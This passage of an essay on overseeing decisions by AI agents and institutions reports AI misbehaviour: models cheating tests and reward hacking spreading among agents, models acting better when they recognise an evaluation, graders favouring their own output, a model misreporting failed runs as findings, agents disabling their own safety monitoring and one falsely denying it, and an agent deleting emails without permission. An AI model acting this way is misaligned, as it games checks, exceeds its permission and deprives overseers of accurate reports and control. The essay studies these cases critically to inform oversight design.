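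A colleague who trusted the same method would have repeated the error. The original file would not always have been enough either. In 15% of the reversals the agency obtained new information from the claimant, and in another 7.5% the information had arrived after the first decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people when necessary information was missing. A reviewer has to be free to question the rule and to ask for missing facts.

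According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed in the final review had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Where the wage data were the problem, staff reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to supply one, so some of those claimants may have cheated. The 85% therefore measures how many findings the agency could not justify. This is the right measure for a fraud penalty, but it does not show how many people were innocent.

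The state could undo only part of the harm. People had lost wages and tax refunds, and prosecutors had charged some with crimes. WKAR (2017) reports that the state dropped charges against 186 people in July 2017. The state refunded $20.8 million, but in 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

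The system ran for nearly two years, but a very small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem in the first month. If staff with the right rules and access to claimants had redone 20 of the computer's findings then, they would probably have reversed about 17.

### Cases with known answers

Random samples provide little information about rare errors, but an organization can mix decisions it knows to be wrong, and others it knows to be right, into a reviewer's ordinary work. The share of the wrong decisions that the reviewer approves gives b directly, and the share of the right ones gives a. Anthropic did the first half of this when it planted dangerous commands among permission prompts.

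The number of planted cases limits the precision of the result. If a reviewer approves 20 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for b runs from about 13% to 29%. The planted errors can be of the most serious kind, even if such errors are rare in practice. A hospital can test whether its pharmacists would stop a fatal prescription by planting one, as long as someone intercepts it before it reaches a patient.

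Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose she finds 40 of 50 planted errors in a set of contracts, along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about 80% of the total, so there were about 15 and she missed about three. Real errors are often subtler, in which case she missed more. The method also cannot reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

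Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted cases, and this is becoming harder to ensure when the reviewer or the agent is an AI model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer in planted cases than it is at work. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

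### AI systems as graders

An AI grader could check every decision instead of a sample, at little cost. Its verdicts are useful only if it can detect the errors, which is especially doubtful when it grades its own work or that of a similar model.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against its standard for employees. No model met that standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let these models choose between their own drafts and its employees' would therefore sometimes discard the better draft.

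In an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A similar model grading the work could easily have overlooked the mistake, and might have praised the finding if it had the same misunderstanding.

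A model that gives its own answer a high mark may be biased, or the answer may be good. To tell these apart, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI models grading medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside models give it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did. Models favoured answers from other models by the same developer about as much. Removing the grading criteria did not weaken the effect. Hiding the author's name seems unlikely to help, since telling the graders who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

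The same tendency appears when models grade descriptions of images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the models tested favoured their own output to some degree, and models in the Qwen family mostly favoured each other. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

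Part of models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers comes from inability. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong is likely to grade the same wrong answer as correct, even if another model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. This reduced the apparent self-preference by nearly 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only slight favouritism when models graded stories by related models.

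A grader may pass a wrong refusal because it favours familiar reasoning or because it cannot detect the error. The refusal gets through either way, so the difference matters less to someone relying on the grader than to researchers, but it does affect the remedy. A grader from another developer should be less likely to favour the agent, although it will not help with problems that are too hard for both. An organization can test for either fault by planting known errors in the agent's own style and counting how many the grader passes.

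### Learning to pass the test

The main objection to judging by results is that agents and organizations learn to satisfy the measure. Michigan's auditor had criticized the agency for failing to collect fraud penalties. A system that imposed tens of thousands of penalties would have looked like a success by that measure. The Board of Veterans' Appeals similarly reported high accuracy while counting only a narrow class of errors.

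In AI research, reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether it spreads between agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer it expected.

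In this set-up, only incorrect code could pass all the tests, so a firm that relied on them would have accepted every cheat and rejected every correct solution.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any submissions to read. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

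Cheating then spread. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents where nobody marked submissions as accepted or rejected. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

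Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task contained a test that honest work could not pass, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary work. The one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely than those that had not to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% vs. 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

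Defenders of process review can reply that records of how an agent reached a result help to expose this kind of cheating. A cheat and a genuine solution can get the same test result, but reading the code can reveal the difference. When Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Inspecting the work also exposed cheating that peralice had at first mistaken for a grading error. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. An agent's own report of success cannot replace testing the result or inspecting the work. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), agents looking for a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the improvement produced by a human-devised one, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

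However, detecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Nearly all the reviewed cheats were marked as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps.

Agents can also learn to satisfy a check on their process. Vaid cites 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected reward hacking. When the researchers also used the monitor's verdicts to train the model, it kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. An organization should therefore keep some of its checks out of training, so that it can still use them to find out what the agent does.

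### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a decision before it takes effect depends on the check's cost and the average loss it prevents. Let q be the share of decisions that are wrong and L the loss avoided by stopping one. As before, the check approves a right decision with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, so it catches an error with probability 1 − b. The average saving per decision is q(1 − b)L.

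Each check costs C in time or computing. It also wrongly stops a share 1 − a of the right decisions, and each of those stops costs W in delay and extra work. The check is therefore worth its cost when

q(1 − b)L > C + (1 − q)(1 − a)W.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's payments are wrong and that a wrong payment loses the whole sum. An employee spends $20 worth of time checking each payment, catches 80% of errors, and wrongly stops 2% of good payments at a cost of $30 each. Checking then costs about $20.60 per payment on average and saves an average of 0.8% of the payment, so it is worthwhile for payments above about $2,600.

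Now suppose that an AI check costs five cents to run, catches 60% of errors and wrongly stops 1% of good payments. It is worth using on payments above about $58. About 86% of its cost comes from wrongly stopping good payments, so making the check more accurate would lower that threshold much more than making it cheaper to run.

If the firm uses the AI check on every payment, the employee's check becomes less valuable, because only about 0.4% of the payments that reach her are wrong. Those errors are probably also harder to spot. If she catches 40% of them, her check is worth its cost only for payments above about $12,700.

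The rule treats each check as a filter for one decision, so it undervalues checks that reveal a common cause. It would count redoing one Michigan fraud finding as saving one person from a penalty, but redoing the first few could have led the agency to fix the fault before it affected tens of thousands of others. A firm should therefore sample some small payments even when the rule would not justify checking each one. It also needs the sample to estimate q, and it has to keep estimating b because agents may learn to pass the check.

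When a wrong decision could do great harm, the firm can stop checking only if the error rate is very low. Suppose an agent sometimes asks to delete a database, and a wrong deletion would cost $1 million. If the same employee does the checking, it is worth its cost when more than about 1 request in 39,000 is wrong. To show that the rate is lower than that, the firm would need more than 116,000 requests without an error, so a clean sample of 300 is far too small.

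## What procedure is worth apart from accuracy

If a reviewer's only purpose is to catch errors, one who never catches any is not worth paying, and the firm might as well let its agent act alone. Many people would still object that somebody must have the right to make the decision, and that the agent doesn't have it, however good its decisions are.

### The argument from entitlement

This objection can be broken into four steps:

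1. Some decisions belong to particular people. How to invest a woman's savings is up to her, or to someone whom she or the law has put in charge of them.
2. Anyone else who makes that decision wrongs her.
3. Being right about what to do doesn't give anyone the right to decide it.
4. Someone can therefore make the correct decision and still wrong the person it belonged to.

The argument for requiring approval does not depend on the approver's accuracy. If a woman agrees to everything her financial adviser suggests without reading it, her agreement is no evidence that the investments are good. But if he buys the same shares without asking her, he has made a decision that was hers to make.

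The philosopher David Estlund defends the third step in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argues that one can always answer an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best should be in charge.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar conclusion about surgery in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905). Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that instead. The court described the operation as skilful and successful, though Mohr said it had damaged her hearing. It held that the surgeon had acted unlawfully because she had not consented, but that a jury setting damages should consider his good faith and any benefit to her. A good result could therefore reduce the damages but could not make the operation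 lawful. However, people have an unusually strong claim to control their own bodies, much stronger than a firm's claim to control its filing system.

The second step needs an exception for emergencies. The Minnesota court accepted that a surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim to save life or limb, because the patient would presumably agree.

The third step is more controversial. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a person normally has authority over someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by taking that person's directions than by relying on his own judgment. On this view, being reliably right can help give someone authority. But a single good decision would not be enough, and Raz makes an exception where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. If an agent has a better record than the manager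 who approves its payments, the firm has a good reason to give it wider permission. The entitlement argument implies only that the agent may not widen its permission itself.

### When an agent oversteps and gets it right

One test of the argument is the agent that deleted a user's unimportant emails when she had asked only for suggestions. If it deleted exactly the emails she would have chosen, she lost nothing she wanted, but she didn't get to decide for herself as she had asked. That is a small wrong, which is consistent with the argument.

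The user can also approve the deletions afterward by telling the agent that they were fine. Similarly, under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a principal can ratify an unauthorized act if she knows the important facts. The law then generally treats the act as if she had authorized it from the start. But the choice is the user's, and she can't make it properly if the agent hides what it did.

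Even someone who cares only about results can be misled by excusing each unauthorized act that turns out well. Suppose an agent exceeds its permission 100 times. In 95 cases this saves the firm $50, and in the other five it loses $2,000. Nearly every overstep looks like a success, but together they cost the firm $5,250. If only one of the 100 had gone wrong, the firm would have gained $2,950. Someone who looked only at results would then have no complaint, but under the entitlement argument, it was still for the firm to decide whether to take the risk.

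ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports a more serious case than deleted emails. OpenAI described two incidents in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

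Even if both agents did their assigned work perfectly, that would be a poor defence here. Monitoring protects people other than the user who gives an instruction, and that user may have no power to switch it off. Weaker monitoring also makes it harder to find out whether the results were good. The false denial made matters worse because nobody can ratify or reverse an action they don't know about.

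In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. The model must not hide its actions from human auditors, and it needs new authorization to continue past an agreed stopping point. Text that it finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority by default, so malicious instructions in a vendor's note could not authorize anything. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the rule about failing a task as a response to fears that AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish one.

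This strictness can delay correct payments. In the truck loan task, a model paid the correct amount while holding an approval for $20.47 more. If the bank's rule counted as part of the code, the model would have to stop and ask for a new approval while the customer waited. The bank could avoid much of this by approving payments "up to" a limit, but it can't foresee every mismatch.

The draft is also not evidence of how Microsoft's models behave. The company was not yet using it in training, and planned to revise it towards the end of the year and use the revised version to guide its work from 2027.

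The entitlement argument also raises a question about Microsoft's position. Models are to follow the code first, then the organizations that build products with them, and then users. Customers choose to buy the service, but a job applicant rejected by a customer's agent has agreed to nothing, so any right to decide about her has to come from somewhere else, such as employment law. Hennis notes that the ranking doesn't change legal duties or contracts.

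Following a chain of command works badly when the chain is slow or unclear, or when someone has compromised the human authority. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes cases of each kind. Suppose an agent running a building's systems detects a burst pipe at three in the morning. It could close the main valve, but it lacks permission and the manager isn't answering. The emergency exception suggests that it should act. But an agent that can declare emergencies could use them to excuse almost anything, much as OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission. It would be safer for the owner to decide in advance which protective steps the agent may take when nobody answers, such as closing a valve or holding a payment, though this wouldn't cover emergencies nobody had foreseen.

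### What survives a rubber stamp

Procedure can also make someone answerable for a decision, give people a way to contest it, limit how much one person can do alone, and leave a trail from which others can learn. How much of this survives when the approver is a rubber stamp depends on whether she could refuse if she wanted to:

| | She could refuse but doesn't read | She cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
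| **Entitlement** | Mostly survives | Lost, unless the real decider was entitled |
| **Someone answerable** | Survives if she had time to read | The wrong person takes the blame |
| **A way to contest** | Survives if somebody else hears appeals | The same |
| **Limits on power** | Weak, but she may refuse an extreme request | Lost |
| **A trail for learning** | Survives as a record of actions | Misleading about who decided |

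A manager who approves payments without reading them still has the right to approve them. She may be failing in her duty to the firm, but the agent that pays after her approval has not exceeded its authority. In the humanities grants case, by contrast, the chairman could not refuse, so his name on the letters did not give the people who made the decision the authority they lacked.

An appeal does not depend on the first approver. A tenant can contest a refusal that nobody read if the city tells her about it and the person who hears the appeal can change it. This may help few people, because most never appeal, as in Michigan's fraud cases.

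Limits on power are the hardest to measure, because they matter most in rare cases. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public reaction was so strong that the administration appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks. Someone who carries out every routine order may still refuse an extreme one, and even an unsuccessful refusal can alert others. Replacing such people with software that never refused would remove this protection, although the approval rate for ordinary decisions might not change. Davidson's hard cases include lawful orders that would concentrate power within a country.

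If some of an agent's payments turn out to be wrong, a complete log also lets the firm find other payments it made in the same way, even if nobody read the log at the time.

### Being heard and being placated

One objection to valuing procedure for its own sake is that fair procedures can make people accept bad decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Their view of these authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, not just on whether they got what they wanted. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

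Letting people speak can make a procedure seem fairer to them even when they can't affect the decision. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), the experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some could give their opinion before he set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

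In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Robert MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". It can help people live with an unwelcome decision, but authorities can exploit people's wish for fair treatment by offering only the appearance of it. Suppose a city has a kind employee listen to every tenant whose rent grant its AI agent has refused, then confirm the refusal without looking at the file. A tenant with a good claim may go home feeling respected and never appeal, leaving the agent's mistake uncorrected.

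People have good reason to care about being heard. Respect has some value even to someone who loses, and neither elections nor trials would work if the losers accepted only results they agreed with. These reasons support hearings that could change the decision, but a hearing that can't change it deceives people about how much say they have. The entitlement argument doesn't depend on people's satisfaction either, since a satisfied tenant may still have lost money she had a right to. The city would learn more from counting how often hearings change a decision, and redoing some of the cases, than from asking tenants whether they felt fairly treated.

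### Blame without control

Making someone answerable helps only if it is the right person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the wrong person can be held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

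One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misunderstood the situation partly because of misleading instruments. A manager who sees "payment matched" beside an approve button could be in the same position if the software displays those words before the match is complete.

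*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a discussion site run by the European Commission, describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. The signature makes the radiologist liable, but no real review takes place. The post also argues that human review of AI cannot work at all, citing a prominent law firm that filed briefs with invented citations, but one firm's failure cannot show that. The volunteers who reviewed agents' actions were considerably more accurate with better information, though none of them had to review a thousand actions.

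Assigning responsibility according to control would answer Elish's objection. If a hospital sets a pace at which nobody could read the scans, it should answer for the resulting errors, while the radiologist should answer for mistakes she had the time, information and power to prevent. The judge in the humanities grants case did much the same when she looked beyond who had signed. Removing the human approver would not be enough, because the organization might then blame the software, leaving nobody answerable.

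### A licence for flawed systems

A rule that a human must approve each decision can also make it easier to use a system that nobody should use. Ben Green examined 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, so the policies give governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. An official can dismiss criticism of the software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the software's makers and buyers can then blame that person, which is the problem Elish describes.

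Green does not show how many flawed systems governments adopted because of these rules, and some agencies might have used the same software without any human review. An approver who adds no accuracy may still preserve some of the other benefits of procedure. But neither point justifies using a system that makes too many mistakes. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

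That seems right for government decisions that people cannot avoid. It would be excessive for a small firm that uses an agent to sort its invoices, though the firm can still measure what its reviewer catches before relying on her. Requiring human approval does the most damage when it replaces a test of the system. If the system has to pass the test first, the approver can take responsibility and hear objections without anyone having to pretend that she will find the errors.

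### What directors owe

Company directors face the same temptation to treat a tidy process as proof that they have done their job. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. This duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case.

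Corporate directors who have a reasonable monitoring system are usually not liable if it fails. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim because the board had a reasonable reporting system and a bad outcome did not prove bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. The company was subject to food-safety rules and inspections, but the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

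This is a sensible limit on personal liability, since careful directors can be unlucky, but it is a poor guide to whether a company's controls work. In *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026), Erpenbach argues that a clean process is evidence of diligence but no substitute for it. Her main concern is that an approval can remain in place, with its paperwork in order, after the thing the board approved has changed. Staff may start to treat a tool's advice as the decision, or use a tool that summarizes documents to rank them. A supplier's update may also change how the tool behaves.

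Erpenbach recommends that boards keep checking whether a system still has the role they reviewed, and treat major updates and new uses as reasons to reopen the approval. This is a recommendation about good practice rather than a statement of what courts require, and reopening every approval after every update would take up most of a board's time. A change of role can make a system less accurate, but it can also take the system outside what the board approved. If a board approved a tool to summarize job applications and managers now use it to reject applicants, the approval does not cover those rejections, even if every one is correct.
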